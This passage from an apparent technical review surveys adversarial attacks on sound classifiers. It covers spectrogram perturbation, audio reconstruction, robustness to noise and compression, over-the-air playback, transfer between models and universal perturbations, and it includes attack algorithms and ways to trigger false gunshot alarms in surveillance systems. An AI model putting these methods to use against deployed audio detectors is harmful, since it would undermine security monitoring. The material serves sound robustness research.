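This is nearly true of consistent arrays that include the phases. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that the inverse transform then recovers the waveform directly. But the classifiers in the 2022 study receive magnitudes, for which the claim fails in both directions. Turning a waveform upside down leaves every magnitude unchanged, so the original and the flipped waveform have the same array. If digital silence longer than a window separates two barks, flipping either bark alone also leaves the magnitudes unchanged, so four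 waveforms have the same array. Nobody would hear the difference, so this failure is harmless.

The other failure matters to an attacker because most altered arrays don't correspond to any waveform, so converting one to audio and back gives the classifier a different array from the one the attacker computed. MFCCs make this worse because they keep perhaps 20 numbers per column. The practical conclusion of the 2022 study could still be right, because an approximate conversion may preserve enough of the perturbation for the attack to work, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

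The usual way to estimate missing phases is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984. *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017) sets it out as a loop that starts from a random waveform:

1. Compute the spectrogram of the current waveform, with its phases.
2. Keep those phases and replace the magnitudes with the desired ones.
3. Convert each column t back into a short stretch of sound, zₜ.
4. Combine the overlapping stretches into a new waveform and repeat.

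The last step takes a weighted average at each sample n:

x[n] = Σₜ zₜ[n] · H[n − t·u] / Σₜ H[n − t·u]²

where H is the window and u the step between windows, as before. Neighbouring stretches usually disagree about the samples they share, and the average is the least-squares compromise between them.

The mismatch between the desired and actual magnitudes shrinks with each round until the algorithm settles, but it can settle on a poor answer. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) found that the algorithm often failed to recover a signal from its true magnitudes, even after several random starts. *Phase Retrieval* (2015), a survey, links success to substantial overlap between windows. An attacker has an advantage over someone restoring a lost recording because the attacker has the phases of the original sound.

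### Gradient steps with a projection

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, used those phases. Instead of computing an adversarial spectrogram and converting it at the end, they returned to the consistent arrays after every gradient step. Their classifiers recognised musical genres from Fourier magnitudes, with windows of 1,024 samples that overlapped by half. Each round of the attack works as follows:

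1. Move the magnitudes a short way along the gradient, towards a chosen wrong genre, and set any negative values to zero.
2. Attach the original recording's phases, convert the array to a waveform and compute that waveform's magnitudes.
3. If the total change is now too large, shrink it in proportion until it meets the permitted SNR.

The second step is a single pass of Griffin-Lim with known phases instead of random ones. Kereliuk's group found that one pass was enough in practice. The next round computes its gradient from a nearly consistent array, so the attack can make up for whatever the projection removed. The attack stops when the network gives the wrong genre enough confidence, or after 100 rounds.

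They compared two networks on the Latin Music Database, with no artist in both the training and test sets. One network classified each 46-millisecond frame separately and combined the results over the recording. The other was convolutional and processed 100 frames (2.35 seconds) at a time. Both were 63% accurate before the attack. With no effective limit on the perturbation, the frame-by-frame network's accuracy fell to 3% at an average SNR of 37.8 decibels. The convolutional network's accuracy fell only to 21%, at an average SNR of 9.6 decibels, so the perturbations used against it had over 600 times as much power relative to the music as those used against the frame-by-frame network.

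Kereliuk and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more robust to this attack, but the result may depend on how the attack was run. With no limit on the perturbation, a well-tuned attack should fool any network on every recording, so its failure on the remaining 21% shows that the search ran out of rounds or got stuck. The attack also used the same step size on both networks, which may have suited one better than the other. The 28-decibel gap is large enough that the networks probably do differ in robustness, but a better search could narrow it.

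On the other dataset, GTZAN, which has 100 clips in each of ten genres, the attack could make the network give one song any of the ten labels. Across ten songs, the average SNR was 34.5 decibels when the attack had to reach 50% confidence in the wrong genre and 26.8 decibels when it had to reach 90%. The network labelled the finale of a Mozart symphony "reggae" at an SNR of 21.1 decibels. Kereliuk and colleagues describe the changes as certainly perceptible, unlike those in the image studies they were following. The distortion was minor, though, and left the pitches, rhythm and instruments intact.

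### Rebuilding audio after the attack

Four years later, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) used a simpler order in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, attacking the spectrogram first and rebuilding the audio once at the end. They also used GTZAN, cut into five-second segments, and trained one convolutional network on spectrograms and another on waveforms.

Their headline results are two drops in accuracy. BIM reduced the spectrogram network from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% that guessing would give with ten equal classes. Rebuilt adversarial audio reduced the waveform network from 78.29% to 27.91%. These look like two stages of one attack, but they come from different spectrograms and different attacks:

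| Network and input | Without attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, mel | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Spectrogram network, Fourier | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Waveform network, audio rebuilt from Fourier | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

The researchers rebuilt audio only from Fourier spectrograms, to which they attached the original phases. Unaltered recordings rebuilt this way were almost identical to the originals, with an SNR above 90 decibels. The waveform network did as well on them as on the original audio (77.99%), so the conversion caused none of the drop in performance.

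For mel spectrograms, the experimenters had to rebuild the audio with Griffin-Lim, and the result was too noisy to test. Even without an attack, the rebuilt audio had an SNR of only 8.7 decibels. The perturbation was more than 40 decibels below the music, so the reconstruction errors were much louder than the perturbation. This is the strongest evidence against the "bijectively convertible" claim. Two of the three authors of the 2022 study had earlier helped run this experiment. Most current sound classifiers take mel input, so the successful half of the experiment does not apply to them.

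The FGSM perturbations were stronger than the BIM ones, with an average SNR of 14.6 decibels compared with 20.2. This may explain why FGSM did more harm to the waveform network although it had done less to the spectrogram network. Koerich and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same strength, so some of the drop to 28% could be what any noise at that level would cause. They also did not run the rebuilt audio through the spectrogram network, which would have shown directly how much of the perturbation survived.

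On average, the four people who compared pairs of clips on desktop speakers noticed the change in every pair, and most called it a small background noise. The researchers had cited 20 decibels as the level at which a perturbation becomes imperceptible, and they call these results disappointing.

### Attacking the audio from the start

An attacker who backpropagates through the spectrogram computation to the audio samples can alter the sound directly, without reconstructing it from a spectrogram. Subramanian and colleagues attacked their five networks from the 2018 contest this way, using six clips from each of the 41 classes of FSDKaggle2018.

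FGSM did poorly at an SNR of 20 decibels, changing the label of 31% of clips, only ten percentage points more than white noise of the same strength. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner changed the label of nearly 100% of clips, with perturbations that had about a thousandth of the FGSM perturbation's power. FGSM's single large step probably takes the input well beyond the region where the first gradient is useful. The table gives the average SNR of the two stronger attacks.

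| Network | Input | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Log-mel | 52.5 dB | 52.1 dB |
| Convolutional and recurrent | Log-mel | 49.4 dB | 50.6 dB |
| Gated convolutional | Log-mel | 51.0 dB | 51.3 dB |
| DenseNet | Log-mel | 55.4 dB | 55.7 dB |
| DenseNet | Waveform | 41.8 dB | 45.6 dB |

The averages over the five networks are 50 and 51 decibels. A summary table in the same study gives 41.8 and 46.2, but 41.8 is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the DeepFool figure for the waveform DenseNet.

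The two DenseNets, convolutional networks in which each block also passes on its input, allow the clearest comparison of front ends. DeepFool fooled the log-mel version using perturbations with about a twentieth of the relative power it needed for the waveform version, and Carlini-Wagner needed a tenth. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that waveform networks might be more robust, which is consistent with the logarithm's steep slope in quiet bands. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the waveform network still failed on nearly every clip at perturbations with less than a ten-thousandth of the recording's power.

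The study's SNRs for targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, listed as 93 to 109 decibels for pairs of instruments, need a correction. A perturbation 109 decibels below the recording would be quieter than the rounding error in an ordinary 16-bit audio file. A later paper by the same group gives an average of 50.5 decibels for this attack, roughly half the earlier values. Multiplying by 20 instead of 10 in the decibel formula would explain the difference. Both papers give about 56 decibels for L-BFGS. If the lower Carlini-Wagner figure is right, the targeted attack needed louder perturbations than L-BFGS, the opposite of what the first study concluded.

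### Noise, compression and echoes

The later paper, *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019), reclassifies the adversarial recordings from the first study after applying changes that often happen to audio. Some recordings returned to their correct label, some kept the adversarial label, and some were given a third label. The last column shows how many unattacked recordings kept their correct label after the same changes.

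| Treatment | Correct label restored | Adversarial label kept | Third label | Clean recordings unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 20 dB SNR | 73.72% | 3.40% | 22.87% | 86.67% |
| White noise, 40 dB | 63.69% | 31.68% | 4.61% | 97.89% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 17.58% | 81.00% | 1.41% | 99.84% |
| Reverberation | 67.07% | 4.09% | 28.83% | 82.85% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 50.23% | 45.02% | 4.75% | 93.98% |
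| MP3, 128 kbps | 15.71% | 83.66% | 0.63% | 99.92% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz and back | 47.85% | 42.36% | 9.78% | 85.77% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 41.71% | 27.93% | 30.34% | 55.36% |

Noise at 20 decibels restored the most labels, but it also changed the labels of 13% of clean recordings. Noise at 40 decibels seems the better choice, since it changed the labels of only 2% of clean recordings and its restoration rate was only ten percentage points lower. Resampling to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz, did more harm than good.

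The noise has to be louder than the perturbation to work. At 40 decibels it had about ten times the perturbation's power, and at 60 only about a tenth. Noise also works better when the attack has a smaller margin. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, and the wrong label had an average probability of only 35% for its examples, compared with 71% for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples. Noise at 40 decibels left 16% of the DeepFool examples adversarial and 44% of the Carlini-Wagner ones.

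The averages combine very different results from individual networks. Noise at 20 decibels restored 98% of labels for the log-mel DenseNet but 59% for VGG13. For the waveform DenseNet, the best treatment was resampling to 20 kHz, which restored 98% of labels. Resampling removes everything above 10 kHz, so the perturbations evidently depended on those frequencies. For VGG13, neither 20-decibel noise nor reverberation restored any gunshot labels, an exception that would matter to a surveillance operator.

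The attacks in this experiment were not designed to survive any of these changes. They searched for the smallest perturbation that worked on one exact sequence of samples, so disturbing those samples unsurprisingly often made the attacks fail. The results show that quiet adversarial examples are fragile, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who expects noise or MP3 compression and plans for it.

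Louder perturbations are harder to remove. Su and colleagues, whose attack on sound event detectors had average SNRs of 13.6 and 20.2 decibels, applied similar treatments to their adversarial examples. Gaussian noise reduced the share of frames altered as intended from 91.8% to 80.9% for the transformer, and from 81.8% to 80.3% for the older detector. Judging by how much the overall SNR fell, this noise was about 17 decibels below the recordings, slightly louder than the noise that removed nearly all of Subramanian's adversarial labels. Downsampling had a larger effect, reducing the share to 50.9% for the transformer and 72.0% for the older detector.

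Speech research offers a newer way to make perturbations last. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, perturb a neural network's internal representation of speech, then turn it into audio with a vocoder, a second network trained to generate sound. The vocoder always outputs a waveform, so the method also avoids inconsistent arrays. On English recordings, a speech recogniser got 75% of words wrong under this attack, and between 57% and 79% after four kinds of preprocessing meant to remove adversarial noise. Under ordinary PGD on the waveform, preprocessing cut the error rate from 61% to between 8% and 46%. Bhattacharya and colleagues' codec attack on urban sounds has a similar design, so its perturbations could plausibly last too, though speech results alone can't establish this.

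For images, the nearest equivalent of MP3 compression is JPEG, which also discards detail that people are unlikely to notice. As Subramanian and colleagues recount, Kurakin's group tested adversarial images against JPEG compression and Gaussian noise while trying to make examples that still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Other researchers later made adversarial stickers and 3-D printed objects. Image and sound attacks therefore face the same obstacle, and the image work shows that it can be overcome. Comparing survival rates would mean little unless the perturbations were matched in strength, because Subramanian's were so quiet.

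### Playing the perturbation aloud

Playing an adversarial recording through a loudspeaker into the classifier's microphone is the equivalent of photographing a printed image. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, explains that loudspeakers and microphones amplify some frequencies and weaken others, and that reflections from the walls arrive late and blend with the direct sound. Subramanian's reverberation test covers only the reflections, which the group simulated by combining each recording with the measured echo of a large hall.

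Speech attacks can survive playback if the attacker simulates it while computing the perturbation. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) minimises an average over many simulated rooms and bursts of noise:

E over h, w of [ J( MFCC( h ∗ (x + B(v)) + w ), t ) + c · ‖v‖ ]

Here v is the perturbation, B is a filter that limits it to 1,000–4,000 Hz, h is the echo of one room, w is white noise and t is the phrase the attacker wants. The symbol ∗ means convolution, which adds the room's echoes to the sound. A perturbation that relies on exact sample values does badly on this average, so the search favours one that works in many rooms.

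Researchers on voice attacks have since tested playback systematically. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) recorded voice attacks in a soundproof studio, combining three loudspeakers, which cost from about $50 to $300, with three mobile devices. Even this study covers only the easiest conditions, because the microphone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker.

There appears to be no comparable test for environmental sounds. In one surveillance study, Su and colleagues added their perturbations digitally. In another, *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, Ntalampiras (2022) digitally attacked the log-mel input of a network that sorted city sounds into background, gunshot and car crash with 99.1% accuracy, and left reverberation to future work.

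Ntalampiras found it far easier to cause a false alarm than to hide a real event. JSMA made the classifier mistake nearly 100% of background sounds for gunshots or crashes. No attack hid more than about 15% of real gunshots and crashes, even when it could change each spectrogram entry by a full standard deviation. JSMA tended to add new energy to the spectrogram rather than distort what was there, which helps to make traffic resemble a crash but not to remove a loud bang. Playing the attack through a loudspeaker would probably widen the gap, because a loudspeaker can cancel a sound only if its timing is almost exact, and nobody knows the waveform of a gunshot in advance.

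An attacker could also add ordinary noise instead of computing a perturbation. *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (2021) evaluates convolutional networks against background noise and white noise on several security-critical detection tasks. Such noise doesn't depend on exact sample values, so playback should weaken it less than it weakens a quiet, computed perturbation.

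## Whether a perturbation made for one model fools another

Most attackers do not have the weights of the classifier they want to fool, but they can train a substitute for the same task, compute adversarial examples against it and try those examples on the target. This requires neither gradients from the target nor the queries that Alexandropoulos's black-box searches need. The approach works only if the attacks transfer to the target, so transfer largely determines how much protection an operator gains by keeping a model secret.

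### Transfer between image classifiers

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks on the same 1,000 photos. They computed each perturbation on ResNet-50 and tried it on other networks. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255, which is four times the usual limit when measuring robust accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how often some of the untargeted attacks succeeded.

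| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 33–55% | 12–19% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 18–37% | 8–16% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 37–58% | 15–28% |
| GRA, a newer attack | 97.5% | 82–85% | 46–73% |

BIM fools ResNet-50 twice as often as FGSM does, yet it transfers less well to all seven other networks. Its many small steps apparently fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the others don't share. The momentum version reduces this problem by following a running total of past gradients,

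gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

where μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Each step then moves every pixel by the sign of g, so a direction that helps at only one point counts for less.

Making another network give one chosen label is harder. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a standard targeted attack had average success rates of only 0.6% to 2.8% against transformers, and an improved version reached 1.0% to 7.7%. *RaPA* (2025) reports much higher rates for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to transformers. Removing random weights from the substitute during the attack raised the average from 33.3% to 45.0%. The test settings differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a low transfer rate may be due more to the attack than to the networks.

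In these experiments, all the networks look at the same picture. Two sound classifiers do so only if they share a front end.

### Two conflicting results for sound

Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) made adversarial spectrograms for ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet and tested each network's examples on the other two. They report a "transferability ratio" for each pair, which ranges from 0.480 to 0.774. The table shows the average of the six ratios for each dataset and type of input.

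| Dataset | MFCC | Fourier spectrogram | Wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-10 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ESC-50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| UrbanSound8K | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

On this evidence, well over half of all attacks transfer. Subramanian and colleagues found much lower rates in 2019, when they tested the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples made for each of their five networks, 492 per network, on the other four. The highest rate was 9.96%, for examples made for the gated convolutional network and tested on VGG13. None of the examples made for the three VGG-type networks, which all take log-mel input, fooled the waveform DenseNet, and only one made for the log-mel DenseNet did.

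The experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter. Esmaeilpour's group (2022) altered a 128 by 128 picture and gave the same picture to the second network, whereas Subramanian's group (2019) altered the audio, which each network then processed with its own front end. Esmaeilpour's perturbations had no fixed upper limit on their size, while Subramanian's were nearly the smallest that worked, with average SNRs between about 42 and 56 decibels. Esmaeilpour's three image networks received identical input, but only three of Subramanian's five networks shared all their spectrogram settings.

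A smaller difference is that Esmaeilpour's group started from pre-trained versions of the image networks, and networks with similar training may share weaknesses. They also don't say whether the ratio includes clips that the second network misclassified even without the perturbation. If it does, some of the apparent transfer is ordinary error, especially with MFCCs, for which ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 70%.

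### The same networks under a louder attack

A later paper by the same group, *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2020), helps to separate these explanations. Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues used the same five networks and dataset and again altered the audio, but they allowed larger perturbations so that the attacks would be quick to compute. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG13 stopped when the network gave the chosen wrong label a probability of 95%, the SNR fell below 20 decibels, or 5,000 steps had passed. The resulting SNRs averaged about 29 decibels, compared with 52 for VGG13 in the earlier study, so the perturbations had roughly 200 times as much power relative to the recordings.

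The attack succeeded against VGG13 on 1,479 of the 1,600 test clips. The researchers then tried those examples on the other networks, counting only clips that the network being tested had classified correctly before the attack.

| Network attacked with VGG13's examples | Input | 2019, about 52 dB | 2020, about 29 dB | 2020, same wrong label as VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent | Log-mel, same settings as VGG13 | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
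| Gated convolutional | Log-mel, same settings as VGG13 | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet | Log-mel, shorter step between windows | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet | Waveform | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

For the two networks that share VGG13's front end, transfer rose about sevenfold, so the size of the perturbation probably explains most of the conflict between the 2019 and 2022 results. These perturbations went through the audio and still transferred more than 40% of the time, so high transfer doesn't require altering the spectrogram directly. With no upper limit on perturbation size, transfer ratios of 0.6 or 0.7 are unsurprising.

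The 2019 figures are a further hint that loudness matters. Examples made for the waveform DenseNet fooled the three VGG-type networks 2.0% to 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% to 1.6% for those made for the log-mel DenseNet. Fooling the waveform DenseNet had required perturbations 10 to 14 decibels louder. If similar input mattered most, the log-mel examples should have fooled the VGG-type networks more often.

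The smallest perturbations should transfer badly because they stop just past one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is almost certainly in a slightly different place. When Esmaeilpour and colleagues attacked waveform networks, multiplying the altered recordings by a small random number restored the correct labels even on the network they had attacked.

The 2019 and 2020 results aren't perfectly comparable because the later attack was targeted and also aimed for high confidence. The comparison can't show whether transfer rose because the perturbations were louder or because VGG13 made its mistakes with more confidence, though both follow from giving the attacker a larger budget. Within the 2020 study, successful examples were only slightly louder than failed ones, by 0.2 to 2.4 decibels on average, against a standard deviation of about 6 decibels. The clips whose attacks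 transferred were also ones that both networks had classified with less confidence before the attack.

### Does the front end block transfer?

Subramanian and colleagues conclude in the 2020 study that perturbations barely transfer between models with different front ends. The table's figures for the two DenseNets, 8.9% and 4.5%, may overstate the transfer. Judging by the group's earlier tests with white noise, random noise at 29 decibels could plausibly have as much effect.

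For each clip, the attacker chose a wrong label for VGG13 at random from 40 possibilities. If the log-mel DenseNet's mistakes were unrelated to that choice, about one mistake in 40 would match it, which is 0.22% of clips. The measured rate was 0.2%. In the gated convolutional network, 70% of the successful attacks produced the label chosen for VGG13.

The attack on VGG13 hardly transferred to either DenseNet. It is less clear whether the front end is responsible. The log-mel DenseNet uses the same window length and 64 mel bands as VGG13, but it starts a new window every 4 milliseconds instead of every 16. It also has a different architecture and comes from a different team. The recurrent and gated networks are modified versions of VGG13 by the same team, so every pair of models that shared a front end was also closely related. The log-mel DenseNet was also more confident about the original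 clips, which would make it harder to fool whatever its input.

One processing step, rescaling the spectrograms, does seem unimportant to transfer. VGG13 normally receives spectrograms rescaled using the mean and standard deviation of the training set. When the researchers retrained it without this step, transfer to the two related networks fell by only about two percentage points.

They also tried to make the substitute, VGG13, more like its target by training it on the target's output probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. An attacker who can query the target for its probabilities could do the same. Copying the log-mel DenseNet raised transfer to it from 8.9% to 12.2%, with larger gains on some sounds (for flutes, from 34% to 57%). Copying the recurrent network left transfer to it at 41.4%, and the share of clips given the attacker's chosen label fell from 23.6% to 9.2%.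 The researchers had also left out mixup, a training method that blends clips, so distillation may not have caused the fall.

In their 2022 study, Esmaeilpour's group recommend using MFCCs to limit transfer because ratios were lowest with them. This is a weak reason to choose MFCCs. The average gap between MFCCs and wavelets is about 0.11, the ranges for individual pairs overlap, and the researchers didn't match the strength of the perturbations. MFCC models were also less accurate and slightly easier to fool directly.

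A decisive experiment would vary the front end and the architecture separately. Researchers could train one network, such as CNN14, with several window steps, numbers of mel bands and types of input, then train several architectures on one fixed front end. Transfer between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights would show the highest rate to expect. Every attack would alter the audio at fixed SNRs of, say, 50, 40, 30 and 20 decibels, with random noise at each level for comparison. If transfer fell sharply whenever the window step changed but not when the architecture changed, the front end would be the cause. Including a transformer such as PaSST would also help, since none of these sound studies tested one and image attacks transfer less well to transformers.

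There is some evidence that an attack can fool more than one type of model when the perturbation is loud. Koerich and colleagues computed perturbations on spectrograms, and the audio they rebuilt from the perturbed spectrograms also fooled a waveform network. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found that attacks on convolutional networks can also fool support vector machines.

### One perturbation for many recordings

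A universal perturbation has to transfer between recordings. The attacker computes one fixed sound v in advance and adds it to whatever the microphone picks up. This would suit an attack on live audio, where nobody knows the next sound. In symbols, the attacker wants

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to recording x, δ is the share of recordings that may escape and ξ limits the size of v.

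Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such perturbations for photos with an iterative method. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, adapted it to sound:

1. Take a training clip and add the current v. If the label changes, move on to the next clip.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes the clip across a decision boundary, and add that change to v.
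3. If v is now too large, clip it back to the limit, and continue.

The search stops once v fools 90% of the training clips or after 100 iterations. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group used DeepFool for the second step, while Abdoli's group used DDN, another small-perturbation attack, because it can also target a chosen label.

The iterative method ignores any clip it has already fooled, even if v barely pushes that clip over the boundary. Abdoli's group therefore proposed a penalty method, which uses a batch of 100 clips at a time to minimise

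20 log₁₀ RMS(v) + c · max( f_y(x + v) − maxⱼ≠y fⱼ(x + v), −κ )

The first term is the perturbation's level in decibels, where RMS is the root mean square of its samples. The second is the Carlini-Wagner penalty, where f gives the network's raw scores and y is the correct label. For untargeted attacks, the researchers set κ to 40, so the penalty keeps falling until a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by 40. That margin should help the perturbation work on unseen clips. To keep samples within range, the method uses the same tanh substitution as Carlini and Wagner.

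### Success rates on UrbanSound8K

Abdoli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others. The table gives the untargeted results. The last column shows the average success of the penalty method's perturbation against the other four networks.

| Network | Iterative: success | Iterative: SNR | Penalty: success | Penalty: SNR | Penalty: success on the others |
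|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% | 25.2 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB | 49% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% | 22.9 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB | 52% |
| EnvNet-V2 | 66.9% | 25.0 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB | 47% |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 24.0 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB | 15% |
| SincNet with VGG19 | 83.8% | 26.4 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB | 24% |

The penalty method did better on every network, though on four of the five it also used a louder perturbation. The largest gain was on 1D CNN Rand, where the iterative perturbation fooled the network on 91% of the clips used to compute it but only 41% of new ones.

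Even perturbations computed from a single recording fooled 1D CNN Gamma on an average of 70% of the test clips, at an SNR of 18.5 decibels. The rate was highest for a jackhammer recording (80%) and lowest for an idling engine (56%).

Louder perturbations again transferred better. The three perturbations with SNRs near 20 decibels fooled the other networks about half the time, while SincNet's, at 30 decibels, fooled them only 15% of the time. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, and SincNet's iterative perturbation also transferred poorly at 24 decibels. Still, the pattern agrees with the change between Subramanian's two studies.

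Targeted universal perturbations made with the penalty method succeeded on 85% to 97% of clips against the networks they were made for, but mostly on only 10% to 16% against other networks. If Abdoli's group averaged over the ten possible targets and counted clips that already had the target label, unaltered clips would score 10%. The highest transfer rate was 25%, so targeted transfer with this method was slight at best.

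All five networks take waveforms, so none of these rates applies directly to a spectrogram classifier. The closest to one is SincNet with VGG19, which passes the waveform through 227 learned filters, stacks their outputs into a two-dimensional map and feeds it to an image network. It was about as vulnerable as the other four.

More direct evidence comes from speech. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, trained a neural network to produce universal perturbations, which fooled an MFCC-based recogniser of spoken commands 90% of the time. An MFCC front end evidently does not prevent universal perturbations from working, but there appears to be no comparable figure for a spectrogram classifier on ESC-10, ESC-50 or UrbanSound8K.

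Xie and colleagues also attacked 1D CNN Rand on UrbanSound8K. Their perturbation fooled it 91% of the time when they had access to the network, and 69% of the time when they computed the perturbation on EnvNet-V2 instead. With Abdoli's penalty method, the rate for that pair of networks was 39%. The 69% includes clips that 1D CNN Rand misclassified even without the perturbation, about 17% of the total. Excluding them, the rate is at least 63%.

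### How this compares with images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made universal perturbations that altered each pixel by at most 10 grey levels. These changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet photos on the networks they were made for, and 39% to 74% on other networks. Abdoli's untargeted penalty attacks had a similar range of success rates on the original networks but a wider range on others, from 10% to 70%.

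The strength of the perturbations is harder to compare. In another version of the image attack, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for an average photo, which gives an SNR of 28 decibels. The attack still succeeded on 82% to 90% of photos. Fooling four of the five sound networks took perturbations 4 to 9 decibels stronger. However, a photo's Euclidean length includes its overall brightness, which has no counterpart in a waveform. If the image perturbation were measured against the photo's contrast alone, the SNR would be lower than 28 decibels, so the difference doesn't mean that sound classifiers are more robust.

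The number of classes also affects the comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations push most photos towards a few dominant labels. Forcing every input into one class would change nearly all the labels on ImageNet, but only about 90% on a dataset with ten roughly equal classes.

Listeners could hear the added noise in the sound examples but still recognised the original sounds, much as in Vadillo and Santana's test with spoken commands. But Abdoli (2021) reports in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Audio Classification* that the attack failed when some of the altered recordings were played from an iPhone to a MacBook's microphone.

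## Why spectrogram classifiers are vulnerable, and whether images differ

Most explanations for adversarial examples apply to both photographs and spectrograms. Small changes add up over a large input, networks learn patterns that people ignore, and small training sets leave decision boundaries poorly determined. Spectrograms may also be vulnerable because the logarithm magnifies changes in quiet passages and because networks designed for images treat frequency like vertical position. The argument that small changes add up has the most support. Whether sound classifiers are more fragile than image classifiers is still open, because experiments that attack the audio and visual inputs of the same system have produced conflicting results.

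### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, close to any given input, a network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the input's entries. Because the input has many entries and the attacker can move all of them in the harmful direction, changes too small to notice one by one can add up to a large change in the score.

A spectrogram of 128 by 128 has 16,384 bins. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker changes each bin by 0.01. The typical shift in the score is

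aligned with the weights: 16,384 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.64

random signs: √16,384 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013

Random changes mostly cancel out, so the computed change has 128 times the effect. That ratio is the square root of the number of bins, so it grows with input size. Heinrich and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bird sound classifiers, and add that a small change to the spectrogram can grow into a large change in the network's internal representation.

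The results of Subramanian and colleagues fit this argument. Their audio had 32,000 samples a second, so a five-second clip has 160,000. For a linear score, white noise would need √160,000 = 400 times the amplitude of the best computed perturbation to have the same effect, a difference of 52 decibels. In the experiments, DeepFool changed nearly every label at an average SNR of about 50 decibels, while white noise at an SNR of 20 decibels changed 21% of labels. The actual gap is therefore well over 30 decibels.

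The FGSM results show that the networks are close to linear only over short distances, which limits the argument. If they were fully linear, a single FGSM step at 20 decibels would have been far larger than necessary and would have fooled them on almost every clip, but it changed only 31% of labels.

The argument also doesn't explain why the correct label's lead is so small, since evidence for that label adds up over the bins too. If a bark shifts each bin by 0.02 in the direction of that bin's weight, it adds 3.28 to the score, and a perturbation of 0.01 per bin removes only half of that. The size of the input explains why a computed change has so much more effect than a random one, but a small change can flip the label only if the network's evidence in each bin is also weak.

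The attacker also does not need to control thousands of bins separately. Dettmer and colleagues' filters had only 64 or 128 adjustable gains, yet accuracy on ESC-50 fell even at small settings. But each gain affected every frame in its band, so the change still covered the whole spectrogram.

The same arithmetic applies to images. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 numbers, the dog bark's log-mel spectrogram has 27,648, and a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528. The square roots are about 55, 166 and 388. If only input size mattered, a spectrogram classifier would fall between the two kinds of image classifier in vulnerability.

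### The logarithm magnifies quiet changes

A log-mel spectrogram shows energy on a logarithmic scale, so the same added sound changes a quiet bin far more than a loud one. If the network's score depends on the quiet bins, an attacker can change the score a lot by adding very little sound.

Suppose the attacker adds a component 60 decibels below the recording's peak, or a thousandth of the peak's amplitude. The table shows the most it can raise a bin, which happens when the two waves line up exactly.

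| Original level of the bin | Amplitude before | Amplitude after | Rise | Grey levels out of 255, on an 80 dB scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1 | 1.001 | 0.009 dB | 0.03 |
| −40 dB | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.8 dB | 2.6 |
| −60 dB | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6 dB | 19 |
| −80 dB | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 21 dB | 66 |

Lowering a quiet bin takes even less sound. A component at −81 decibels with the opposite phase cancels about 90% of a bin at −80, which lowers it by about 20 decibels. In practice, the front end limits this effect by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm or by setting a minimum level.

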